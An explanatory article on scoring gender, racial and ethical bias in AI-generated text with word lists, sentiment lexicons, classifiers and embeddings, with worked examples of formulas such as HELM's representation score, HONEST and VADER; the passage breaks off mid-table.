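# Measuring Bias and Ethical Risk in AI-Generated Text with Word Lists and Embeddings

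## Bias, ethical risk and the two kinds of score

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write more reference letters, stories, reports and advice than anyone could read and judge by hand. To find out whether this text treats groups of people unequally or could do harm, researchers often score it with software. Some scores count how often words from a prepared list, such as a list of insults, appear in the text. Others compare meanings by converting words or whole responses into numbers and measuring the distance between them. The results go by names such as "gender bias" or "ethical risk", but it is not obvious that a count or a distance measures these things.

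### What the scores are supposed to measure

*Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, a survey by Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2024), defines social bias as unequal treatment or outcomes between social groups that stem from historical and structural differences in power. Some of the harm is allocational, where one group gets fewer resources or opportunities, as when a résumé screener ranks women lower. The rest is representational, where the text itself demeans or misdescribes a group. Scores for generated text mostly concern representational harm.

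The broadest form of bias is unequal portrayal, where texts about one group differ systematically from texts about another in some respect that matters. Stereotyping, which is more specific, attaches a fixed, general idea to a group, as when a model keeps linking "Muslim" with "terrorist". Toxicity, in the survey's sense, is offensive language that attacks or threatens a group or incites hatred of it. A text can have one of these faults without the others. For example, *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (Lin and Li, 2025) gives the pair "She daydreams about being a doctor" and "He pursues his dream of being a doctor". Neither sentence is hostile, but only the man seems to be working towards becoming a doctor.

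Now suppose that a model has to describe two colleagues with the same record, and writes:

- "She is warm, organised and devoted to her team."
- "He is brilliant, decisive and leads his team."

Two positive descriptions may together express a stereotype, such as the woman as helper and the man as leader, even if neither contains an insult. Psychologists call the first kind of description communal (caring, cooperative) and the second agentic (assertive, taking the initiative). In *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023) found this pattern in recommendation letters written by the ChatGPT of the time. The model described Kelly, a 22-year-old student, as a "well-liked member" of the community with fine interpersonal skills. It described Joseph, who was otherwise the same, as a "natural leader". This difference matters because earlier research on real letters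 suggests that readers consider candidates more hireable when they are described in agentic language.

Newer results are less uniform. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) compared German résumés written by several families of models and found no broad gender difference in the number of agentic or communal words. This is some evidence that the 2023 pattern does not hold everywhere. However, a résumé leaves less room for praise than a letter, and a word count could miss differences in phrasing.

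Ethical risk is a looser concept than any of these. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety evaluation, describes ethical text as text that follows socially accepted moral standards and the law, and contains nothing unethical, inappropriate or misleading. Taken literally, violations would include dangerous advice, coercion, unfair treatment and much else, and the definition doesn't specify whose standards count. *Adversarial Moral Stress Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "semantic ethical risk" for a narrower category, responses that endorse illegal or unethical acts without any toxic wording. For example, a polite explanation of how to pressure an elderly relative into changing a will would probably get a low toxicity score because it contains no rude words.

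How strongly ethical risk correlates with toxicity depends on the texts. *The Moral Consistency Pipeline* (2025) reports a correlation of −0.81 between its ethics and toxicity scores on responses from GPT-4-Turbo and DeepSeek, so the more ethical responses were usually less toxic. About a third of the variation is still unshared, and the correlation could arise partly because both scores depend on the same features of the text.

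### From prompts to a group gap

One pair of sentences cannot establish bias. Perhaps she really is organised and he really is brilliant. What researchers look for is a pattern across many texts, and the usual procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the prompts. These are often counterfactual prompts, identical except for the group they mention.
2. Sample several responses to each prompt. A model normally picks its words partly at random, so a single response says little about its tendencies.
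3. Score every response with the same measure.
4. Average the scores for each group.
5. Report the group gap, as a difference between the averages or as a ratio.

In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) wrote four pairs of student biographies. The two in each pair differed only in name and pronouns. Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, then wrote career-plan essays for the students under two instructions. One told it to consider only experience and skills, and the other steered it towards gender stereotypes. Under each instruction, it wrote 400 essays about men and 400 about women. Each essay's score was the share of its sentences that a trained classifier labelled agentic rather than communal.

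| Instruction | Average, men | Average, women | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.610 | 0.591 | 0.019 | 1.03 |
| Biased | 0.631 | 0.288 | 0.343 | 2.19 |

The gap between the men's and women's essays is small enough to be chance under the neutral instruction (p = 0.105) but very large under the biased one. The size of the gap alone doesn't show which group's average changed. Here the men's average hardly changed and the women's roughly halved, so the biased instruction widened the gap by removing agency from the women's essays.

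A gap near zero can also hide a slant that affects both groups alike, because the gap measures only the difference between them. Under the neutral instruction, the model recommended male-dominated occupations to 67.5% of the men and 67.5% of the women. The gap was zero, but the model still had a strong default towards jobs that men mostly hold.

The choice between a difference and a ratio matters most when scores are low. If 2% of the responses about one group and 1% of those about another are toxic, the difference is one percentage point and the ratio is two. Both are correct, but they give different impressions. Wan and colleagues used an odds ratio for individual words, dividing the odds of an adjective in letters about men by its odds in letters about women. A single subtraction can't compare more than two groups, so *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* (Wan and Chang, 2024) reports the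 variance of the group scores, which is zero when all groups score the same.

Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, turn the procedure into a definition of fairness. Write f(X) for the model's response to a prompt X, and S for the function that scores a response. The model is fair to groups A and B, with respect to S, if

E[S(f(X_A))] = E[S(f(X_B))],

where E is the average over prompts about the group. Gallegos and colleagues relax this a little and allow a gap up to some small tolerance. In both versions everything hangs on S. A model may be perfectly fair with respect to toxicity and quite unfair with respect to agency, and the mathematics offers no help in deciding which of them to care about.

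In work on toxicity, researchers have sampled 25 responses per prompt and kept the highest score rather than the average, because one vile answer may matter more than 24 harmless ones. Suppose 24 responses score 0.05 and one scores 0.90. The mean is 0.084 and the maximum is 0.90, so the same model looks safe or alarming depending on which figure is reported. Gallegos and colleagues also describe evidence that generation settings, such as response length and randomness, can change measured bias enough to produce contradictory conclusions. A gap is therefore hard to interpret unless the prompts and settings are reported with it.

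### Counting words and comparing meanings

The procedure doesn't specify how to carry out step three, and lexical and semantic measures do it differently. A lexical measure depends on which words from a list, called a lexicon, appear in a text and how often. The lexicon sometimes gives each word a number, such as how positive the word is. If a lexicon of leadership words includes "decisive", a program will count that word in the sentence about him, but it will count nothing in "runs the whole department" unless the lexicon also includes "runs". The advantage of a lexical measure is that anyone can see which words produced the score.

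A semantic measure uses embeddings, or compares what texts assert. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, a sentence or a whole text. Software learns these numbers from large amounts of writing, in such a way that items which people use similarly end up close together. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Take these invented values:

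- "he" = (4, 3)
- "she" = (3, 4)
- "leader" = (2, 0)
- "warm" = (0, 2)

Each embedding is an arrow from the origin of a graph. The standard measure of likeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two arrows. To compute it, multiply the numbers position by position, add the products, and divide by the lengths of both arrows:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) / (|a| × |b|)

"Leader" has length 2 and "he" has length 5, because √(4² + 3²) = 5. Their cosine similarity is (2×4 + 0×3) / (2×5) = 0.8. For "leader" and "she" it is (2×3 + 0×4) / (2×5) = 0.6. In this toy space, "leader" is therefore closer to "he" by 0.2, and by the same calculation "warm" is closer to "she" by 0.2. "He" and "she" are very close to each other, at 0.96, which makes sense because both pronouns fill the same slots in a sentence. Length doesn't affect cosine similarity, so every result would be the same with "leader"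 at (20, 0). Cosine similarity ranges from 1 for arrows that point the same way, through 0 for arrows at a right angle, to −1 for arrows that point in opposite directions.

In this example "he" and "she" are seed words, the words chosen to represent a group in a measure. A difference of 0.2 means that "leader" occurs in contexts more like those of "he" than those of "she", but it does not show that anyone has written anything unfair.

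Older methods gave each word one fixed embedding. Current language models compute a word's embedding based on the sentence it appears in, and other systems produce a single embedding for a whole response. Some bias measures use a model's internal representations, while others use embeddings of the text it wrote. Gallegos and colleagues warn that associations inside a model are only weakly or inconsistently related to bias in what it does when people use it.

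Some measures combine lexical and semantic methods. One lexicon in the survey gives each word a gender score that its makers derived from embeddings. The final score still comes from looking up words, so the measure counts as lexical. The semantic ethical risk score in *Adversarial Moral Stress Testing of Large Language Models* is mostly lexical despite its name, because it uses word patterns and lists of synonyms to check responses against templates of unsafe guidance.

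### Learned classifiers: toxicity and regard

A learned classifier is trained on example texts that people have labeled, and it then assigns a label or a probability to new text. It is not limited to a fixed word list, but nobody can tell directly from the model exactly why a sentence got its score.

Trained classifiers can be much more accurate than word lists on subtle differences. Wan and Chang tested several methods of sorting sentences into agentic and communal. Matching words against lists was right 46.65% of the time, and a sentiment classifier, which judges whether the tone is positive or negative, was right 52.28% of the time. Both results are close to chance for a two-way choice. A classifier they trained for the task reached 91.69%. However, the test sentences were probably clearer cases than most real writing, because an OpenAI model had paraphrased them with instructions to sound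 agentic or communal.

The best-known toxicity classifier is Perspective API, a free online service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. This is wider than the survey's definition, since a comment can be rude without targeting any group. The service returns a score between 0 and 1. According to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a score of 0.8 reflects the classifier's confidence that a comment is toxic, on the artificial assumption that half of all comments are, and does not measure the comment's severity or the share of readers who would object to it.

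Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study the service, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models. They also collect its known errors. Early versions scored "I am a gay man" as toxic, apparently because of the identity term alone, and an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Possible replacements include Detoxify, an open classifier that was trained on Jigsaw's data and therefore reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, and OpenAI's moderation service, whose underlying model may change without notice. The open models Llama Guard and ShieldGemma instead apply a written policy that the user supplies. Scores from these tools will not be interchangeable with Perspective's.

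Regard is a classifier score for the attitude a text expresses towards a group, as distinct from its overall tone. *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2019) introduced it because one can be positive while the other is negative. "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone" is sad in tone but makes the reader think well of XYZ. "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy" is cheerful in tone but makes the reader think badly of XYZ.

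To build the classifier, the researchers had two language models complete openings such as "The woman worked as" and replaced the group's name with XYZ so that it could not sway the labellers. Three people labelled each of 360 results, of which the researchers kept 302. Sentiment and regard labels agreed closely for sentences about how others saw a person (a correlation of 0.95) and less well for sentences about jobs (0.70), where the wording is often neutral and the judgement depends on the occupation. The best classifier got just under 80% right, but on only 30 test sentences, so a single sentence changes the accuracy of a run by over three percentage points.

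They then scored 500 completions from GPT-2, a 2019 model, for each group and context. When the openings were about work, regard was more negative for Black people than for white people, for women than for men, and for gay people than for straight people. When the openings were about reputation, regard was more negative for men than for women.

Regard scores would probably be of little use for the two sentences about colleagues, though. Both sentences describe the person favorably, so a regard classifier would likely label both positive and show no gap. A sentiment classifier would do the same, and toxicity scores should be close to zero for both.

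Two terms from the social sciences help to keep such problems apart. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought them into the study of fair software in *Measurement and Fairness*. Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when repeated. Construct validity is how well a score measures the thing it is named after, the "construct", which is something like bias or intelligence that nobody can observe directly. According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), random error damages reliability and systematic error damages validity.

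Perspective shows how reliability can fail. After Jigsaw retrained the classifier without publishing a version history, other researchers rescored the same standard set of prompts and found that 49% fewer counted as toxic. Validity is harder to check, and Jacobs and Wallach treat it as a matter of degree that needs supporting argument. A toxicity classifier that gave the two sentences about colleagues a score near zero on every run would be highly reliable but worthless as a measure of gender stereotyping.

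## Scores that count words from a list

Lexical measures are transparent, require little computation even for millions of responses, and always give the same result for the same text. These advantages have kept them in use. *FairLangProc* (2025), a software package for fairness research, includes two counts of group mentions and a check for hurtful words, and the 2026 comparison of German résumés relied on counts of agentic and communal words. However, the formula that turns the counts into a score can affect the result as much as the text does.

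### How often a text mentions a group

The simplest lexical measure compares the number of male words with the number of female words. *Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models with a Gender-Equalizing Loss Function* (2019) reports it as a ratio, so a text with 60 male words and 40 female ones would score 1.5. OpenAI's researchers ran a related test on GPT-3 when it was released in 2020. According to *A Survey on Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023), they gave the model openings of the form "The [occupation] was a" and measured how likely it was to continue with male or female words. Male words were more likely for 83% of the 388 occupations. That test requires the model's internal probabilities, so researchers who have only the finished text must count words instead.

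The best-known counts come from HELM, a large benchmark that Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) describe in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*. They define social bias as "a systematic asymmetry in language choice", which is narrower than the definition in Gallegos and colleagues' survey because it leaves out differences in power. Their first measure, demographic representation, works as follows:

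1. Count every occurrence of each group's listed words across all the responses. The two gender lists have 20 words each, such as "she", "daughter" and "aunt" for women.
2. Divide each group's count by the total for all groups, which gives its observed share.
3. Compare the observed shares with reference shares, which by default are equal.

The comparison uses the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

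score = ½ × Σ |observed share − reference share|

In Liang and colleagues' example, four short responses together contain five male words and two female ones. The score is ½ × (|5/7 − 1/2| + |2/7 − 1/2|) = 0.214. The score is 0 when each group's words appear equally often, and its maximum is 1/2 for two groups and 2/3 for three.

The second measure, stereotypical associations, repeats the calculation using only the responses that contain a particular term, then averages the scores over a list of professions or adjectives. Three of the four example responses mention a mathematician. Together they contain three male words and one female word, so "mathematician" scores 0.25.

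The two sentences about colleagues in the previous section can serve as two example responses. The first contains "she" and "her", and the second contains "he" and "his". Two of the four gendered words are female and two are male, so demographic representation is 0, a perfect score. The adjective list includes "warm", "brilliant" and "decisive". "Warm" occurs only alongside female words and the other two only alongside male words, so each adjective scores 0.5, the maximum. The score for stereotypical associations is their average, so it is also 0.5.

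The sentences express a stereotype, as the score suggests, but the score would be the same if he were warm and she were brilliant and decisive, because the formula does not account for the direction of the association. The score would also have been 0 if the model had written both sentences in one response, because all three adjectives would then occur in a text with two female and two male words.

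Small samples also raise the score. Suppose a model has no gender preference and picks each gendered word at random, with equal odds. A term that occurs with only one gendered word scores 0.5. With four gendered words the score averages about 0.19, and with 100 it averages about 0.04. An average over hundreds of adjectives, many of them rare, could therefore suggest bias even if the model has none.

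Liang and colleagues themselves warn that counts can be brittle. Their example is marking, where writers specify a group only when it seems unusual. If a model writes "male nurse" for men and plain "nurse" for women, "male" adds to the count of male words near "nurse". A stereotype that nurses are women would then appear in the counts as an association between nurses and men.

The score also depends on the reference distribution. Equal shares are easy to defend for two genders, but less so for groups of very different sizes. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) uses population figures instead where they exist. It examines HolisticBias, a set of test prompts, and reports a "severe" skew, with White identities making up 18.6% of the racial and ethnic terms but 58.9% of the population. The total variation distance over the five categories is 0.43 when the reference is the population,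 but only 0.17 when it is an even split. Both results are valid, but an even split is probably the better standard for test prompts, where every group needs enough examples, while population shares make more sense for a set of stories about life in one country.

Word counts also miss groups that have no list. HELM's racial measure covers White, Hispanic and Asian people, whom it identifies by surname, but has no list for Black people. *Tackling Bias in Pre-trained Language Models* (Yogarajan, Dobbie and colleagues, 2023) similarly criticizes bias research in general for concentrating on two genders and on well-resourced countries such as the US, and gives the Māori of New Zealand as an example of an overlooked group. A model could leave Māori people out of every story it wrote without changing its HELM score.

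Other projects have nevertheless adopted both measures, including *CLEVA* (2023), an evaluation platform for Chinese models. Demographic representation is most useful for finding groups that a model hardly ever mentions. You can't detect this kind of erasure from a single response, since nobody expects every story to include every group.

### Which words appear near a group

HELM's association measure counts a gendered word anywhere in the response, even if it is 300 words away from "mathematician" and refers to someone else. Bordia and Bowman (2019), in *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models*, looked only at a window around each word, with ten words on either side. Their co-occurrence score for a word w and two groups A and B is

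score(w) = log [ P(w | A) / P(w | B) ]

In its simplest form, P(w | A) is w's share of the words near group A's words. A score of 0 means that w is equally common near both groups' words, and the sign shows which group's words it is more common near.

Suppose that in a set of stories, the windows around female words contain 5,000 words and the windows around male words contain 10,000. "Leader" appears 10 times near female words and 40 times near male words. The shares are 0.002 and 0.004, so with A as women and B as men, the score is log(0.5) = −0.69. "Leader" is twice as common near male words, after adjusting for the larger number of words in their windows.

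Papers make that allowance in different ways. *Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models with a Gender-Equalizing Loss Function* reports one version of the score that uses raw counts and another that uses probabilities. The raw counts here give log(10/40) = −1.39, a fourfold gap. The formula that Bordia and Bowman print also divides each share by the frequency of that group's words in the whole text. If male words are twice as frequent as female words, and the shares are those above, this division cancels the remaining difference and the score is 0. The same 50 occurrences of "leader" can therefore give a fourfold gap, a twofold gap or no gap, depending on the formula.

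The conventions also vary in smaller ways. Microsoft's GenBit tool packages the score for general use, and *Unraveling Downstream Gender Bias from Large Language Models* (2023) used it to study AI writing assistance. In that paper, a positive score means that a word leans male, whereas in Bordia and Bowman's paper it means that the word leans female. A ten-word window in the 2023 paper means five words on each side rather than ten.

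To summarise a whole text, Bordia and Bowman ignored the signs and averaged the scores of all its words except gendered words and very common ones such as "the". They did this for three collections of human writing and for text generated by a small neural network trained on each collection.

| Collection | Human text | Model's text | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank (news and other articles) | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
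| WikiText-2 (Wikipedia) | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| CNN/Daily Mail (news) | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.22 |

An average of 0.83 corresponds to words that are about 2.3 times as common near words for one gender as near words for the other. The slope of 0.40 means that a word that scored one point higher in the training text scored only 0.40 higher, on average, in the model's text. The models may have weakened the associations they learned, but random error in the words' scores would also flatten the slope. That error is probably large, because most words in any text are rare.

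The next table shows the problem when each group has the same number of words near it. The first and fourth rows have the same score, but the first row's score is based on only three occurrences.

| Near women | Near men | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.69 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 200 | −0.69 |
| 102 | 200 | −0.67 |

Two extra sentences about women turn the rare word from male-leaning to female-leaning but barely affect the common word. If a word never appears near one of the groups, the score is infinite or undefined. The standard error is roughly √(1/a + 1/b), where a and b are the two counts. It is 0.12 for the fourth row and 1.22 for the first, so a score of −0.69 in the first row is meaningless.

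Rare words also tend to dominate rankings by score, because small counts produce extreme ratios most easily. *Measuring Model Biases in the Absence of Ground Truth* (2021) demonstrates this with image labels, using pointwise mutual information, a measure of association whose difference between two groups equals the log ratio above. The 100 labels with the largest gaps towards "man" appeared with "man" only 2.43 times on average. For the top 100 labels under each of two normalised versions of the measure, the averages were 238 and 5,680. Researchers can also set a minimum count, but this could exclude a word they want to study, such as "surgeon", if it is rare.

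Even a stable score can be misread. Gallegos and colleagues point out that harmful words can appear near a mention of a group because the writer is objecting to them, and a ten-word window can't distinguish an insult from a complaint about it. The score is therefore best used to give researchers a list of words to look up in their original sentences, which is much faster than reading everything.

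### Hurtful words

A different approach is to give a model chances to be insulting and count how often it takes them. In *HONEST*, Nozza, Bianchi and Hovy (2021) combined 28 terms for people, half of them male and half female, with 15 sentence openings such as "The woman dreams of being a". This made 420 unfinished sentences in each of six languages. They took the K most probable completions of each sentence and looked up every completion in a lexicon of hurtful words:

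HONEST score = hurtful completions / (number of sentences × K)

The lexicon is HurtLex, which Bassignana, Basile and Patti developed from an Italian list by the linguist Tullio De Mauro. Its words fall into 17 categories, including animals, crime and prostitution. They translated it semi-automatically, and the University of Turin lists versions in more than 50 languages.

The basic English version of BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words, scored 3.55% with K = 20, so about 298 of its 420 × 20 = 8,400 completions were hurtful. With K = 1 it scored 1.19%, which is 5 out of 420. RoBERTa-large, a later relative of BERT, scored 2.62% with K = 1 and 3.05% with K = 20. BERT is therefore less hurtful than RoBERTa-large if only the top completion counts, but more hurtful if the top 20 do. The K = 1 score is closer to what a user would see if the model always chose its most probable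 word. The K = 20 score is more informative about what might turn up occasionally, and it is less noisy because there are so few hits at K = 1.

An HONEST score averages over completions about women and men, so it doesn't measure the gap between them. To measure that gap, Nozza and colleagues split the results by gender and category. In English, 5.51% of BERT's completions about women fell into the prostitution category, compared with 1.13% of those about men. Across the languages and models, roughly 9% of completions about women were words related to sexual promiscuity, and roughly 4% of completions about men were words related to homosexuality. The score counts a completion like "he is gay" as a hit, though the researchers concede that it is not necessarily hurtful.

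A completion counts as hurtful if it contains a single listed word, so longer completions tend to score higher. GPT-2 scored 13% in English with K = 20, far more than BERT, but the two figures are not comparable because GPT-2 could write several words per completion and BERT supplied only one. If each word of a text had a 0.5% chance of being on the list, a one-word completion would be hurtful 0.5% of the time and a 200-word answer 63% of the time. The number of hits per thousand words would be a fairer measure for the long answers of current chatbots.

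However, these scores may have few words to count. According to Lin and Li, developers' safeguards have made explicit bias almost imperceptible in what models write, and the remaining bias is seldom expressed in openly negative words. They contrast "Women are weak" with "women cry", which only implies weakness. The second sentence contains no words from a list of insults. The two sentences about colleagues don't either, so both should score 0.

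HONEST is still useful for flagging problems in models without much safety training and in languages other than English, where fewer tools exist. Its software now also includes English sentences about LGBTQIA+ people from a 2022 follow-up paper. Anyone can read the offending completions behind a high score, which makes it hard to dismiss, but a low score shows only that the listed words are absent.

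### Sentiment lexicons

Sentiment lexicons replace a yes-or-no list with a number for each word. In VADER, which Hutto and Gilbert (2014) designed for social media posts, the numbers can range from −4 for the most negative words to 4 for the most positive. "Good" has a value of 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5. The program adjusts these values by five rules and adds them up:

- **Negation:** if a word such as "not" is among the three words before a listed word, multiply the value by −0.74.
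- **Degree:** an adverb such as "very" directly before the word strengthens the value by 0.293, and one such as "slightly" weakens it by the same amount.
- **Capitals:** a word in capitals gains 0.733 in strength, provided that the rest of the text is not in capitals too.
- **Exclamation marks:** each one strengthens the total by 0.292, up to a limit.
- **"But":** halve the values before the word "but" and multiply those after it by 1.5.

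Finally, the program squeezes the sum x into the range from −1 to 1 with the formula x / √(x² + 15). The results look like this:

| Sentence | Sum | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| The food is good | 1.90 | 0.44 |
| The food is very good | 2.19 | 0.49 |
| The food is GOOD | 2.63 | 0.56 |
| The food is not good | −1.41 | −0.34 |
| The food is not very good | −1.62 | −0.39 |
| The food is not horrible | 1.85 | 0.43 |
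| The food is good but the service is horrible | −2.80 | −0.59 |

Most of these scores are sensible, and a plain word count would have got the fourth sentence wrong. The rules are still crude, though their errors here are easy to trace. "Not horrible" scores almost as positive as "good", which is too high, and "not very good" scores worse than "not good", although many readers would find it milder.

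Hutto and Gilbert report that VADER, a simple program, achieved an F1 of 0.96 on tweets, compared with 0.84 for individual human raters. F1 is a measure of accuracy that penalises both false alarms and misses, and 1 is perfect. According to Sentibank, a collection of sentiment lexicons, VADER also beat seven other dictionary methods on film reviews, product reviews and newspaper editorials. But these tests only measured how well VADER tells positive from negative in texts that express opinions. They don't show that a difference in VADER scores between two groups amounts to bias.

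A simplified lexicon for scoring the two sentences about colleagues might give "warm" and "decisive" a value of 1, "devoted" 2 and "brilliant" 3, and omit the other words. Her sentence would then add up to 3 and his to 4, for final scores of 3 / √24 = 0.61 and 4 / √31 = 0.72. Both are clearly positive, and the gap of 0.11 in his favour comes from the intensity of "brilliant", not from the contrast between helping and leading. If the sentence called her "wonderful" to her team instead of "devoted" to it, the gap could vanish or reverse, but the stereotype would be just as strong.

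The squeezing formula also causes a problem with long texts. The positive word scores in a recommendation letter may add up to 20, which gives a final score of 0.982. In a much more enthusiastic letter they may add up to 30, but the final score is 0.992, only 0.01 higher. Scoring each sentence separately and averaging the results avoids most of this problem.

VADER is a reasonable first check on whether a model writes about one group in a gloomier or more hostile tone than another, but it is much less suited to comparing kinds of praise.

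### Emotion and moral vocabulary

Positive and negative are not the only things that a lexicon can rate. Some lexicons rate words for emotional qualities such as fear, sadness or dominance. Gallegos and colleagues describe how Dhamala and colleagues used ratings of this kind in 2021 with BOLD, a set of 23,679 natural sentence openings. Their formula for a text whose words have ratings s is

score = Σ sign(s) × s² / Σ |s|

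This is an average in which each word counts in proportion to its strength. For example, a text might have three words rated 0.8, 0.1 and −0.1 for fear, where a negative rating means the word is calming. The plain average is 0.8/3 = 0.27. The formula gives (0.64 + 0.01 − 0.01) / 1.0 = 0.64, because the word rated 0.8 gets most of the weight. This suits short texts in which most words are nearly neutral and would otherwise pull the average toward zero. It also makes the score more sensitive to a single inaccurate rating.

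BOLD applies the same formula to gender, using a lexicon that rates words by how strongly they lean male or female. In principle, this can detect a gender slant even in a text without pronouns. The Gender Lexicon Dataset, which Cryan and colleagues published in 2020, also gives a gender score to more than 10,000 verbs and adjectives.

Moral foundations dictionaries score moral language in a similar way. They are based on a theory by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others that moral judgements draw on a few basic concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The original dictionary lists words for the virtues and vices of each concern, such as "protect" and "harm" for care. The usual score is the percentage of a text's words that appear on each list. Later versions instead give each word a probability for each concern, because a word like "betray" may relate to more than one.

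A score of this kind can describe how a text argues but not whether it is right, because people use moral vocabulary to justify bad acts as well as good ones. For example, a response might advise someone on how to get an elderly mother to change her will: "Tell her that a loyal mother protects her family and treats her children fairly." If the dictionary lists "loyal" and "family" under loyalty, "protects" under care and "fairly" under fairness, then 4 of the 14 words are moral words, and all four stand for virtues, yet the advice is manipulative. The dictionaries would be more useful for measuring a group gap, such as whether a model appeals to authority when it advises one group and to fairness when it advises another.

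### Finding the distinctive words

Every measure so far relies on someone guessing in advance which words matter. If a model's output contains a pattern that nobody anticipated, the lists won't detect it. The alternative is to collect texts about two groups and use a statistical test to find the words that distinguish one set of texts from the other.

Wan and colleagues' odds ratio for adjectives is a simple version of this, but it has the same weakness with rare words as the co-occurrence score. The weighted log-odds ratio, which political scientists developed to compare the speeches of rival parties, addresses that weakness in two ways. It adds imaginary occurrences of each word to both sets of texts, in proportion to how common the word is in general, which pulls extreme values towards zero. It then divides the result by its standard error.

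Let a and b be a word's counts in the texts about groups A and B, and n_A and n_B the total numbers of words. Let α be the number of imaginary occurrences of this word and α₀ the number for all words together. Then

δ = log[(a + α) / (n_A + α₀ − a − α)] − log[(b + α) / (n_B + α₀ − b − α)]

z = δ / √[1/(a + α) + 1/(b + α)]

Suppose a rare word occurs once in 10,000 words about women and twice in 10,000 words about men, while a common word occurs 100 times in the text about women and 200 times in the text about men. If α₀ is 1,000, α is 0.15 for the rare word and 15 for the common one.

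| | Rare word | Common word |
|---|---|---|
| Counts (women, men) | 1, 2 | 100, 200 |
| δ | −0.63 | −0.63 |
| Standard error | 1.16 | 0.12 |
| z | −0.54 | −5.50 |

The two words lean towards men by the same amount, but the evidence is convincing only for the common one. A usual cut-off is a z beyond ±1.96, which a word with no real difference would pass about 5% of the time. Testing 5,000 words could therefore produce up to about 250 false discoveries, so words with z-scores furthest from zero are much more trustworthy than those just past the cut-off.

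Marked Personas, which Myra Cheng, Esin Durmus and Dan Jurafsky published in 2023, applies this test to language models. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to describe people of a given race and gender. One prompt, for example, asked the model to imagine being an Asian woman and describe itself. The name refers to the linguistic idea of markedness. Gallegos and colleagues explain that the method compares language about marginalised groups, which are "marked", with language about groups that society treats as the default, such as white people and men. For Black women, the method identifies words that distinguish their descriptions both from those of white people and from those of men.

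The distinctive words for the marked groups tended to present them as exotic or different. They included "petite" for Asian women, "vibrant" for Latina women and "resilient" for Black women. The models' descriptions also contained more racial stereotypes than descriptions people wrote for the same prompts. These results are for models from 2023, and the words might well be different now. The same method could be used unchanged to find the new words, whereas a fixed list would still contain only the old ones.

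Many of the words it found are compliments. A hurtful-word list would ignore "resilient", and a sentiment lexicon would probably score it as positive, but when a model often uses it for Black women and rarely for anyone else, the pattern suggests that hardship defines them. The statistics can't establish what a word implies about a group. A high z for "hijab" in descriptions of Muslim women might reflect a stereotype, or just the fact that some Muslim women wear one. Someone who knows the group's history has to read the words in context to judge whether they reflect a stereotype.

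## How word lists are made and what they misread

Two researchers counting insults in the same text can get very different results just because they used different word lists. *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) merges nine widely used lists of abusive and taboo English words, including HurtLex. The lists have 30,062 entries in total but only 21,263 distinct ones, so at least 59% of the distinct entries appear on only one list.

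### How people compile lists

Experts wrote some of the oldest lists. De Mauro compiled the Italian words behind HurtLex for a parliamentary committee on intolerance and hate. Franzese and colleagues point out that this inventory deliberately includes neutral words that people also use as insults, such as the names of animals, plants and occupations. Including them makes the list more complete but guarantees some false hits.

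Crowd workers can rate words as well as supply them. For VADER, Hutto and Gilbert had ten people rate each candidate word, averaged the ratings and dropped words whose ratings varied too much. Volunteers supply the entries for Hatebase, a collection of hate terms, and for the online dictionary Wiktionary, where they also label words as derogatory or offensive.

A quicker way to make a list is to start with a few seed words, which researchers also use to build embedding measures, and have software suggest others used in similar ways. *IYKYK* (2025) describes a version of this method for the private vocabulary of extremist groups. Software finds candidate words from social and temporal patterns in online conversations, and experts then review examples of each word to decide whether it belongs to the group's language.

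Many lists still depend on their makers' sense of what sounds biased. The bias detector *MABPD* (2026) has a lexicon of 793 entries. Its makers took coded terms and political epithets from reference works for one part of it, and filled the rest with phrases they considered characteristic of each category. Only about 45 of the entries are slurs, epithets or coded expressions aimed at a group.

### Lists written by language models

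Language models can now do much of this work. Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, used them to write lists of words that name a group, such as "bride" and "groom", for the demographic representation score. They first set six criteria. A word must:

- name the group or a member of it
- be correctly spelled
- be unambiguous
- carry no stereotyped association
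- not be a compound like "male developer"
- not be a personal name

Some published lists fail these tests, for instance by counting "nurse" as a female word. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Give a model the criteria and some examples, ask for 300 words per group, repeat this 15 times and merge the results.
2. Count how often each word occurs in a large collection of text, and drop words that never occur.
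3. Rank the remaining words and keep the top ones.
4. Have a person check each of these against the criteria.

For gender, the researchers compared the results with a respected list of 222 word pairs, of which 171 passed their own check.

| List | Female words | Male words | Share of reference list found (female, male) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B, unchecked | 589 | 426 | 53%, 54% |
| GPT-4.1, unchecked | 1,154 | 1,358 | 80%, 84% |
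| GPT-4.1, ranked and checked | 142 | 142 | 56%, 56% |

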